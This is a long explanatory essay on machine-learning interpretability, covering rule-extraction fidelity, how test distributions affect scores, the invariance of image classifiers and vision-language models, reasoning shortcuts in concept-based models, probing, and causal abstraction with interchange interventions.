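Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, illustrated the conflict between accuracy and fidelity with a test example that the network gets wrong. Extracted rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, while rules that give the right answer lose fidelity to the network. Zhou and colleagues had earlier built an extraction algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one configuration and the reverse with another, and scoring the rules on both measures offered no way to choose between the two configurations.

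This conflict between fidelity and accuracy doesn't appear in the example. "A and B" has both the highest fidelity and the highest accuracy of all 16 rules, because the network's mistakes are a minority in every cell. To copy the network's mistakes on pictures with A alone, a rule over letter lists would also have to answer "yes" to the 90% of those pictures that the network gets right. Only a learner that had details missing from the letter lists could gain fidelity by giving up accuracy.

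Among rules over letter lists, fidelity and accuracy favor different rules once the network is wrong about most pictures in some cell. If the network answered "yes" to 60% of pictures with A alone instead of 10%, the rule "A" would have a fidelity of 87% and an accuracy of 75%, while "A and B" would have a fidelity of 82% and an accuracy of 100%.

For Zhou, which of the two rules is better depends on the researcher's purpose. If the researcher wants an accurate, readable system and is using the network only as a tool to obtain it, fidelity is irrelevant and "A and B" is the better rule. If the researcher wants to understand how the network works, accuracy is irrelevant and "A" is better. Zhou added that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable for this second purpose, because they cannot show how the network works.

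The letter-image work has the second purpose, so fidelity is the relevant measure. Feng and colleagues make the same choice when they compare a concept with the model's own answers instead of the correct labels. In their example, a model decides on loans, and whether an applicant later repaid has no bearing on how much the applicant's profession influenced the decision.

Some quantities look like measures of fidelity but depend on the designer's labels. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* notes that its completeness score can be computed for a dataset by using the correct labels in place of the model's predictions. For the letter images, the letter list would then have a ceiling of 100%, because the designer defined the labels by the letters. The ceiling would be the same for every network trained on the images, including one that had learned nothing.

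Close imitation was a poor guide to good driving for the decision trees described in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, which were trained to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees reproduced more than 99.9% of the original programs' actions on unseen data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. One reason may be that small errors add up, since each action affects the next situation the car is in. Errors don't add up this way for a classifier that labels separate pictures.

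A single fidelity score can hide a person's failure to predict the network's mistakes, so *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* also measures separately how well people predict a system's correct answers (sensitivity) and its mistakes (specificity). A person who applies "A and B" to the example network scores 100% on sensitivity and 0% on specificity.

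### Which pictures to score on

These figures all assume that the four cells are equally common. Suppose instead that 70% of the pictures contain neither letter, 14% contain only A, 14% contain only B and 2% contain both. This is roughly what we would see if each letter appeared independently in one picture in six. The network and its share of "yes" answers in each cell stay the same.

| | Equal cells | Mostly empty pictures |
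|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of "never positive" | 0.745 | 0.965 |
| Fidelity of "A and B" (the ceiling) | 0.945 | 0.981 |
| Share of the network's "yes" answers that "A and B" predicts | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Share of the uncertainty about the answer that the letter list leaves | 0.33 | 0.44 |

A learner who has understood nothing and always says "no" now scores 96.5%. "A and B" beats this learner by 1.6 percentage points, down from 20. The two rules differ only on pictures with both letters. About 13% of random test sets of 100 pictures would contain no such picture, and the two rules would score the same on those sets.

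The table also shows that fidelity can rise while the rule becomes a worse guide to the network's "yes" answers. With equal cells, 88% of those answers are for pictures with both letters. When most pictures are empty, the figure for the same network falls to 52%, and nearly all its mistaken "yes" answers are for pictures with A alone.

Feng and colleagues separate two questions that a single fidelity score combines: how often the concept is present when the model says "yes", and how often the model says "yes" when the concept is present. They connect the first with the concept being necessary for the answer and the second with its being sufficient. For the concept "both letters are present", the change in frequencies lowers the first figure from 88% to 52%. The second stays at 90% because it depends only on the cell where both letters are present, and the proportions inside that cell don't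 change.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* lists three kinds of data that a researcher could use to calculate fidelity for automated agents: the situations that the original agent encounters, those that its simplified replacement encounters, or a selection of interesting situations. In general, the three give different scores. Similarly, the guarantees that Kůr and colleagues give are all stated for a chosen distribution of inputs. If that distribution is a particular dataset, the guarantees hold for that dataset.

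The right mix of test pictures depends on the test's purpose. If the test is meant to measure how often a person will predict the network correctly in daily use, it should show each kind of picture as often as it occurs in use, and a score of 96.5% for "never positive" is correct. Equal weights for the cells are better for measuring whether the person has learned what the network does with each combination of letters. A researcher can serve both purposes by publishing p(z) for each cell with the total score, so that readers can apply whatever frequencies they need.

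The rule that reaches the ceiling gives the majority answer in each cell, and that answer doesn't depend on how common the cell is. Changing how common the cells are can therefore change the ceiling but not the rule, as long as every cell still has some pictures. Changing the mix of pictures inside a cell is more serious because it can change the majority answer, and so the rule.

Suppose the network outputs "no" for 10% of two-letter pictures, exactly those in which the B is below a certain size. If someone adjusts the drawing program so that 60% of two-letter pictures have such a small B, p(z) for that cell falls from 0.90 to 0.40. With equal cells, the best rule is now "never positive", with a fidelity of 87%, compared with 82% for "A and B". The network's output for any given picture has not changed. Whether "A and B" is the best description of this network therefore depends partly on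 the drawing program.

An exact match is more robust. If the network gives a single answer within each cell, the matching rule's fidelity stays at 100% however the frequencies change, within cells or between them.

### One picture per cell, or none

Running the network on one picture from each of the four cells can't show whether its answers vary within a cell. Each cell gets only one answer, so if we treat the four answers as the network's rule, some rule always fits perfectly. The ceiling then appears to be 100%, but only because of how the test is designed.

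For the example network, the four answers match "A and B" with a probability of 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 79%. In the other 21% of cases, at least one cell's answer differs from the majority answer for that cell. A rule copied from one random picture per cell has an average fidelity of 90% on new pictures, well below the apparent 100% and also below the 94.5% that a researcher could reach by looking at enough pictures to find each majority.

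Larger alphabets make the same error harder to notice. With 26 letters there are 2²⁶ cells, about 67 million. If 10,000 test pictures were spread evenly over them, nearly every picture would be alone in its cell, and a rule that merely stored each picture's answer would seem to reproduce the network. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the rule on one set of pictures and scoring it on another. Estimating the ceiling requires many pictures from the same cell. If 90 of 100 pictures from one cell receive a "yes", the estimate of p(z) is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03.

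A more basic error is to score the rule without running the network. A researcher could compare the learner's rule with the designer's on the four letter lists and find that they agree on all four. That agreement measures the rule's accuracy, and it would be the same if the network were broken.

Standard surrogate explainers for images avoid this error. As *Explainers in the Wild* (2021) describes, the explainer divides a picture into patches and randomly generates lists of zeros and ones that record which patches to keep. It then turns each list back into an image with the other patches removed and runs the black box on that image, so it fits the simple model to the black box's actual answers.

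Turning a list back into an image is easy there, because each list corresponds to one altered version of one picture. *bLIMEy* counts the image representation in LIME, a widely used explainer of this type, as meeting its one-to-one requirement. In contrast, many images can fit the same letter list. A program can draw a picture for "A and B", but it must choose a size, an angle and a position for each letter, and the network's answer may depend on those choices. Drawing several pictures helps only if there are enough of them. In the example, ten random pictures with both letters would contain one "no" on average, but about 35% of such sets would contain none, and the network would appear to give one answer throughout the cell.

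## Do image classifiers use details that a letter list leaves out?

A researcher can test whether a classifier responds to a detail by changing only that detail. For example, she can draw an A and a B, record the network's answer, move the B by one pixel and run the network again. Both pictures have the same letter list, so if the answers differ, any rule that uses only the letter list will mispredict at least one of them.

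The share of pairs with different answers therefore limits fidelity. If the network's answers differ in 10% of the pairs, fidelity on these pictures cannot exceed 95%. Stable answers are weaker evidence that the network ignores details the letter list leaves out, because it may ignore a shift of one pixel and still respond to a shift of twenty.

Most experiments of this kind use photographs, where the name of the object takes the place of the letter list.

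### Shifts and rotations

In the 1980s, Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of modern convolutional networks, to ignore position. Its output stayed the same when he moved, resized or slightly deformed the characters. Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that modern networks are much less stable.

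Researchers ran pretrained networks on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and shifted or resized each image by one pixel. In one test they cropped a square from each photograph, then moved the crop by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. They also tried a filled-in background, and they enlarged the shrunken photograph from 100 pixels to 101. People could not see any of these changes.

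For three of the networks, the top answer changed for 6% to 7% of images in the first test and 18% to 20% in the second. The highest rates across all networks and tests were close to 30%. At that rate, no rule based on object names could match more than 85% of the network's answers. Azulay and Weiss applied the same change to every image instead of searching for a harmful one, so these figures measure how often an ordinary small change alters the top answer.

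The cause is subsampling. Most networks save computation by skipping some of the positions where a filter could be applied. If a network instead applied the filter at every position and added up the responses, shifting the picture would move the responses without changing their sum. But suppose the network keeps only even-numbered positions, and a filter responds only when the tip of an A is exactly at its centre. Shifting the A by one pixel, so that its tip moves from an even position to an odd one, then removes the response.

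One of the networks that Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017) tested in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with about 99% accuracy. When they chose the worst rotation of up to 30° and the worst shift of up to three pixels for each digit, its accuracy fell to about 26%, so most digits had at least one version that the network misclassified. With a random rotation and shift, its accuracy was still about 94%. The random test is more relevant to fidelity, which is an average over the pictures in use.

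Later models have only partly solved the problem. One remedy is to blur the responses before skipping positions, but Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift could still change about 15% of answers when the photograph was at an unfamiliar size. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested models, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2, that were trained on far larger image collections. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the model's internal description of about 40% of test images. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a changed description need not change the answer.

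### Texture and patterns that people miss

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, did so only 22% of the time. Changing an object's texture therefore usually changed the network's answer but not a person's.

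This preference depends heavily on training. When the same researchers trained ResNet-50 on images repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, it chose shape about 81% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported 87% for a very large model trained on a much larger collection of ordinary images. The original finding therefore describes large recent models poorly, though even the 2023 model relied on texture more than people do.

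Networks also use patterns that people don't notice. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image, usually too faint to see, calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether such perturbations exploit meaningless quirks of a network or patterns that help to classify images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with small photographs from ten classes. Each photograph was changed faintly until a trained network assigned it to another class, chosen at random. For example, the network might classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. The photograph was then labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog, and a new network was trained only on such pictures. The labels looked random to a person, yet the new network classified about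 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint patterns that made the first network classify a picture as a cat must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

In a stricter version, all the pictures of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would learn to call every dog by another animal's name, so it would get the test photographs wrong. The new network still got about 44% of them right.

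Researchers can reduce this dependence by training networks on perturbed images with the correct labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy against a standard set of attacks on the same ten classes. The best networks score close to 100% on unaltered images from those classes.

An adversarial perturbation proves that a network's answers vary within a cell, but it may not affect the fidelity ceiling. If all the pictures in use come from a drawing program that never produces the perturbed versions, a rule over letter lists could match the network on every picture that occurs. The hidden patterns would matter once someone scanned letters from paper or used another drawing program.

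### Letters and text in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed six of these models pairs of characters. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. In the size test, one character was 10% to 90% the size of the other, and the model had to decide whether they were the same character. In the rotation test, it had to decide whether turning the first image could produce the second. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, so guessing would score 50%.

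| Characters | Accuracy of the six models, size test | Accuracy of the six models, rotation test |
|---|---|---|
| Printed English (Times New Roman) | 98.8–100% | 50.1–89.3% |
| Handwritten English | 95.4–98.1% | 50.0–68.3% |
| Handwriting in 50 scripts (Omniglot) | 74.2–82.6% | 50.7–76.9% |

The size test roughly measures whether a model treats two pictures from the same cell alike, and for printed English letters the six models nearly always did. But Molmo2-8B, a smaller open model that Qiu and colleagues also tested, accepted only 51% of the resized printed letters as the same character. The lower scores on Omniglot, which includes Braille and other less familiar scripts, suggest that the models' consistency across sizes depends on having seen a character often.

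The rotation scores look much worse, mostly because the models answered "no" to true copies. Nine people who took a 60-pair version of the test made no mistakes. However, judging whether one image is a rotation of another is a different task from reading the letter, so a model could read an A correctly at every angle and still fail the test.

The wording of the question also made a large difference to Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It scored 53% on printed letters with the original question and 90% when it had to choose between "same character, but rotated" and "different characters". With handwritten letters, the new wording made it accept nearly all the true copies but also almost half of the false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% to 89% on printed letters with every wording, so the wording is less likely to explain its mistakes.

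Qiu and colleagues showed the models pairs of images, each made up of an original and a copy turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, and asked them to name the object shown. The images were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Accuracy was 94.5% or higher, but this is limited evidence that recognition is stable under rotation, because a model could name the object from the original alone.

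*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on text in 26 fonts and four scripts. The models read the words almost perfectly, but all of them were poor at identifying the font style. This is consistent with the models' reading not depending on the font, but it doesn't prove it, because a detail can affect a model's answers even if the model can't name that detail when asked.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, cut up, recombined and overlaid the characters of Chinese and English words in ways that left the words readable to people. Models that did well on clean text often produced unrelated or incoherent answers when the words were altered. If the letter list records what people can read, each word has the same list before and after it is altered, but the models' answers still changed.

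### One diagram, five styles

Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, comes closest to changing the drawing while holding the symbolic content fixed. Liu redrew 106 diagrams in four new styles: with thin lines and small circles, with thick lines, turned by 90°, and at 60% of the original size on a grey background. Some diagrams were grids of numbered circles joined by lines, and others were patterns of black and white squares. Liu asked a Gemini model (3.8 Flash) to count things such as the routes between two corners or the separate black regions. Redrawing a diagram did not change the correct count.

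Overall accuracy barely changed across drawing styles. The model answered 59% of the 328 questions correctly with the original drawings and between 59% and 62% with the other styles. It answered every question about the black and white patterns correctly in all five styles.

After the 90° turn, 16 answers went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, so overall accuracy stayed the same. All 32 changes were on questions about the grids, and they affected 13% of those questions. Some of them may have had nothing to do with the drawing, because a model can give different answers when the same question is repeated.

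The model also had to list the lines in each grid before counting, and its mistakes in these lists had a clearer pattern. In the original drawings, it missed 58 of 3,997 horizontal lines and none of 3,802 vertical ones. After the turn, it missed 26 of the 3,748 lines that had become horizontal and none of the 3,941 that had become vertical. The model was thus more likely to miss the same connection between two circles when it ran horizontally on the page.

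The model also missed fewer lines when the drawings had thin lines and small circles, overlooking only four horizontal and three vertical ones. This had little effect on the overall score because most of the model's errors came from counting. When Liu had the model write a program to do the counting, accuracy was 92% on the original drawings and 98% on the thin-line ones. Because the circle size changed too, the improvement can't be credited to line thickness alone.

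On larger grids, the lines the model missed depended on how the grid was turned. When the model read 96 of these grids twice in the original position, it missed 113 lines both times. When the second reading used a copy turned by 90°, it missed only 7 lines both times. With a copy turned by 180°, it missed 23 both times, even though horizontal lines stay horizontal after a half turn. A line's direction therefore cannot fully explain the misses, and its position in the picture probably matters too.

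### What this means for a small letter network

The evidence on position is the easiest to apply to a small network trained on letter images, because subsampling can make any convolutional network sensitive to position. A designer can avoid this by leaving out subsampling, which takes more computation but is practical for small images such as a 64 by 64 bitmap. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks on small photographs, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but the one without subsampling gave the same answer wherever they placed the picture, even at sizes it had never seen in training.

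Even without subsampling, a letter network has to learn to ignore rotation and size. The digit experiment suggests it can, because accuracy in the worst-case test rose from about 26% to about 96% when Engstrom and colleagues added randomly turned and shifted digits to the training set. The letter pictures already vary in size and angle, which should help in the same way.

That protection probably ends near the limits of what the drawing program produces. Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted and resized pictures made networks more stable mainly within the range of changes used in training. On ImageNet, one-pixel changes almost never changed the answer for photographs that closely resembled the training images, but they changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar photographs. A B smaller than any in the training set is therefore more likely to be misclassified than a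 B of ordinary size that has moved.

The ImageNet rates don't apply to letter networks, because ImageNet networks assign one of 1,000 labels, many of them close alternatives, while a letter network outputs only "yes" or "no". Texture bias has no direct counterpart in plain black letters, but a letter network could still rely on another cue that people ignore, such as the total amount of ink.

The evidence on stroke style comes from vision-language models. None of these experiments isolates the effect of background on letters. Liu changed background and size together and found no difference in accuracy. A letter network trained only on pictures with the same white background has had no chance to learn to ignore other backgrounds.

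Vision-language models are generally a poor guide to small networks. They were trained on enormous numbers of pictures and texts containing letters, and their answers can depend on how someone words the question. Their near-perfect scores on resized printed letters are not evidence that a small network ignores size. One Gemini model missed horizontal lines, but that is no reason to expect a letter network to miss the crossbar of an A.

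## Does a matching rule show that the network holds the same concept inside?

Suppose a person infers the rule "A and B are both present" from a few pictures, and the rule correctly predicts a letter network's answers to all 300 test pictures. The rule may match the network only on those 300 pictures, on all pictures from the same drawing program, or on new kinds of picture as well. A stronger claim is that the network has one internal state for "A is present" and another for "B is present", and combines them to produce its answers. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

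### From tested pictures to internal states

A researcher can check whether the rule agrees with the network on the tested pictures just by running the network, applying the rule and comparing the answers. If the person saw those pictures while forming the rule, the rule may have been tailored to them, so agreement on them is poor evidence of agreement on other pictures.

A claim about all pictures from the same drawing program has to be tested on new pictures, sampled at random. A rule that disagreed with the network on 1% of pictures would match it on all 300 pictures in a sample only about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 300 pictures therefore suggests that the true rate of disagreement is below 1%, though no sample can show that it is zero.

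Testing a rule on random pictures from one drawing program doesn't show whether it holds for pictures the program never draws. To claim agreement on new kinds of picture, such as handwritten or much smaller letters, a researcher has to test the rule on them. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show how badly agreement can fail. They trained a network to judge whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd, using pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The network's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.99 on test pairs of these kinds but 0.01 on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one.

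A network can fail this way if it records each digit only as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracts the second from the first. The result is correct for all three kinds of training pair (0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1). For an even digit followed by an odd one, it is −1 instead of 1.

Even agreement on every possible picture would not show that the network has the same internal concept, because a lookup table could agree just as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. The network's answers alone can't show whether it meets the first two conditions.

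The claim about the network's internal states is the hardest to support, but it doesn't imply that a state always agrees with the property it represents, because a state can misrepresent that property.

### Different formulas for one rule

A difference in wording is not evidence of a mismatch, because different formulas can express the same function. Ferri and colleagues listed every formula over three variables that joins up to three terms with "or". Each term joins one to three variables, or their negations, with "and". These 2,952 formulas express only 246 different functions, an average of 12 formulas per function.

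With three letters, a computer can tell whether two formulas are equivalent by comparing their answers on all eight letter lists. For a general-purpose programming language, no method can always decide whether two programs compute the same function. A teacher who doesn't know that two formulas are equivalent may keep looking for an example that distinguishes them, and Ferri and colleagues point out that this search will never succeed.

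A person who concludes "A, or B without A" has therefore learned the same function as a designer who wrote "A or B". The two formulas suggest different steps of calculation, and one may be closer to what happens inside the network, but a researcher would have to examine the network to find out.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A model takes a *reasoning shortcut* when it gives correct answers but its intermediate concepts have the wrong meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A neural network fills in two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed rule stops the car if either is present. The training data show only whether the car should stop. The network can therefore learn to switch on "red light" for pedestrians as well, and the car will still stop whenever it should.

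The mistake matters when someone uses the concepts for anything else. If the car stops for a pedestrian and a passenger asks why, the explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. If engineers add a rule that lets the car drive on in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the car may drive on with a pedestrian in front of it because it has registered the pedestrian only as a red light.

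The same problem can arise with letters. Suppose a system first fills in two slots, named "A is present" and "B is present", and then applies a fixed rule β to them. Let α(z) be what the slots contain when the picture's true letter list is z. The function α is a relabelling of the letter lists. As Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, state the condition, a relabelling leaves every answer unchanged if

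β(α(z)) = β(z) for every letter list z.

If β is "A and B", the list (1, 1) has to stay as it is because it is the only list with the answer "yes". Each of the other three lists can become any of those three without changing the answer. This gives 3³ = 27 relabellings. Only the identity, which changes nothing, gives both slots the meaning of their names. One of the other 26 turns all three "no" lists into (0, 0), so the slot named "A is present" is on only when both letters are present.

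If β is "exactly one of A and B", two lists have the answer "yes" and two have the answer "no". Each list can stay the same or become the other list with the same answer, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 relabellings. Again, only one of them leaves every list unchanged. Another reverses both slots, so that each slot records the absence of its letter.

A second rule that uses the same slots can reveal a shortcut of this kind, but testing more pictures with the same rule can't, since every answer is already correct. If the slots must give correct answers for both "A and B" and "A or B", then (0, 0) and (1, 1) have to stay as they are, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) can each become either (1, 0) or (0, 1). That leaves four relabellings. Adding the rule "A without B" leaves only the identity.

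### When the system also learns the rule

In the letter examples so far, the slots have names and the rule is fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues study models that learn both the concepts and the rule, which allows far more shortcuts. Because the slots in these models have no assigned names, the researchers accept any solution in which each slot tracks one true concept. The slots can be in a different order or have their values renamed, as long as the rule changes to match. With two letters there are eight acceptable solutions, since the slots can come in two orders and each can record either its letter's presence or its absence.

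One can count all the solutions that give correct answers by going through the 16 possible rules over two slots and counting the relabellings that work with each. "A and B" has 216 solutions, of which eight are acceptable and 208 are shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. Letting the rule vary also raises the number of shortcuts from 15 to 160 for "exactly one of A and B", and from 64 to about 100,000 in the paper's odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4.

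Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts of this countable, deterministic kind, then every model that fits the data as well as possible has acceptable concepts and an acceptable rule. The theorem assumes that each picture determines its true concepts and that these determine the correct answer. It also assumes that the model can't become more confident in an answer by spreading probability across concepts that lead to different answers. Both two-letter tasks have shortcuts of this kind, so perfect answers on them don't guarantee the right concepts.

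The experiments compared tasks with and without shortcuts. Tasks included adding two handwritten digits, judging whether their sum was odd, and sorting pictures of two to four objects into three classes defined by a logical formula. The table gives F1 scores for two models that were not told the correct concepts. One learned its own rule, and the other received the correct rule.

| Task | Answers, rule learned | Concepts, rule learned | Answers, rule supplied | Concepts, rule supplied |
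|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Is the sum odd? | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Class of a picture of objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The first two tasks use the same kind of digits, so the drop in concept scores isn't due to digits being harder to recognise. The answers in the odd-or-even task give less information about the digits. When the rule is addition and the same component reads both digits, it must read two 4s correctly to get 8. When the answer is only whether the sum is odd or even, it could read both as 2s and still be right. The models often merged different digits into one concept, which is simpler than distinguishing all ten and gives the same answers.

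In the experiment with the missing combination of digits, correct labels for the concepts, here the digits, raised the score on that combination from 0.01 to 0.40. Training the rule directly on correct digits and answers left the score at 0.01, but doing both raised it to 0.97. Even then, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on that combination when it received the true digits.

The researchers also tried less demanding remedies. They required the model to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, encouraged it to use all the available concepts evenly, and trained it to assign similar concepts to altered versions of a picture. None of these, alone or combined, improved the accuracy of the concepts or the rule on the odd-or-even task. Training on altered versions stopped the models from merging digits, but a model can keep digits apart and still misidentify them.

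Another response is to keep the ambiguity and show it to the user. For "A and B", training only on answers can't determine which of the three "no" lists is right. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's method would give each list a probability of 1/3, by averaging the system's predictions over all the reversible relabellings that preserve the answers. The answers stay the same, but a user can see that the slots are unreliable whenever the answer is "no". In tests with handwritten digits, the method's probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies than those of an ensemble, a group of models trained to disagree where the data allow it.

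### Reading a letter from the activations

An ordinary letter network has no named slots, so a researcher has to look for an internal concept in the network's *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce for a given picture. She can do this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from these numbers. To look for "A is present", she runs the network on many pictures, records the activations of one layer, and trains the probe on some of these records to predict whether the picture contains an A. She then tests the probe on the rest.

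If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the A, but the network may not use it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the copy gives exactly the same answers as the original. A probe could still read the gender perfectly from this neuron. Someone could add a similar neuron for the letter A to any letter network.

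A powerful probe may also do the recognising itself. The bitmap contains all the information about which letters are in the picture, so a large enough probe could learn to detect an A from the raw pixels. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to deal with this by controlling for a probe's ability to memorise or by weighing its accuracy against its complexity. They never agreed on a standard. The paper also shows that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely gives different inputs different internal states even when its weights are random. Information about the input can therefore survive in a network that has learned nothing, so running the same probe on an untrained copy gives a useful comparison.

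Failure is inconclusive too. A simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

### Swapping activations between two pictures

To test whether the network uses a state, a researcher has to change the state and see what happens to the answer. An *interchange intervention* does this by copying activations from one run of the network into another.

Suppose the researcher suspects that a group of neurons represents "B is present", and that the network combines this with "A is present" to compute "A and B". She takes one picture with only an A and another with only a B, and the network outputs "no" for both. She runs the network on the B picture and records the group's activations. Then she runs it on the A picture, but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

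If her hypothesis is right, the later layers now receive "A is present" from one picture and "B is present" from the other, so the network should answer "yes". It can't have copied that answer from either original run, because both produced "no". If the answer is still "no", the hypothesis fails for this pair.

She also needs pairs where the rule predicts no change. If she copies the group's activations from the picture of the B into a run on a blank picture, the answer should stay "no", because there is still no A. A group that just pushes the network towards "yes" could pass the earlier test but would fail this one.

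*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. A high figure can be misleading when most predictions are "no change". Suppose the four letter lists are equally common, the network answers correctly, and the researcher picks both pictures at random. Half of the pictures that receive the activations have no A, so the swap should not change the answer. In half of the remaining pairs, the two pictures agree about B, so the answer should not change there either. A group of neurons with no influence on the answer would therefore score 75% for "A and B". For "exactly one of A and B", it would score 50%.

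The general theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*. It compares two causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each from others. The low-level model L is the network, and the high-level model H is the simpler calculation that it may be carrying out. Here H has the variables "A is present", "B is present" and "answer". Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on H, and τ a function that translates the network's activations into values of H's variables. In Geiger and colleagues' formulation, H abstracts L if

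τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention that the comparison covers. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change in H and running that.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A *constructive abstraction* does show this, by assigning each high-level variable its own group of neurons. The groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

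Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which one neuron computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0. If the inputs are equal, both neurons are at 0. Otherwise, one is positive and the other is 0. The two neurons together therefore represent "x₁ and x₂ are equal", but neither represents it alone.

Trained networks rarely keep each step of a calculation in its own group of neurons. When researchers trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, they found the steps only after rotating the activations, which means describing them by new axes that each mix many neurons. Researchers call a reversible function that redescribes activations in this way an *alignment map*. It differs from the translation map φ, which translates pictures rather than activations.

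Exact abstraction is too strict for a network that makes mistakes. Suppose a network answers "no" to pictures of A and B whenever the B is very small. Its internal state may represent "B is present" and get the small Bs wrong, or it may correctly represent "there is a B above a certain size". The second description fits the network's answers better. Geiger and colleagues argue that preferring the first requires considering more than fit, such as how simple the description is or whether the larger system tends to treat the wrong answers as errors and correct them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows for small mismatches by accepting an interpretation if its output stays within a chosen distance of the network's. It also notes that every circuit, or working part of a network, is trivially an interpretation of itself, so closeness of fit can't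 be the only standard.

### Can an alignment map make any network fit?

The more freedom an alignment map has, the less a successful fit reveals about the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network that meets a few conditions to any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for bitmaps, that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that every layer has states that lead to each possible answer. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers and that the network solves the task.

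The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. If every picture has its own internal state, the map can look up which letters each state came from. After a swap, it can select a state from which the network will produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. A small letter network may not meet all the theorem's conditions, because subsampling can give two different pictures the same state. But the experiments show that maps can also fit networks that don't meet them.

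In one experiment, language models read sentences in which one person gives something to another, and had to predict the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights, which had never learned any language. The map also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that couldn't do the task.

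One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. For the largest language model in the experiment, the fit with a linear map improved roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Geiger and colleagues cite many studies that find concepts stored in a linear form, and in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable in any other way. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear forms, so a researcher who allows only linear maps, to avoid finding concepts that aren't there, could miss some that are.

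Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* shows that a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation can connect two directions in a network's activations that the network itself never connects. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other pushes the output towards a particular answer. The map turns a difference along the first into a push along the second. Sutter, Yao and their colleagues used such a map to make a language model appear to follow the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

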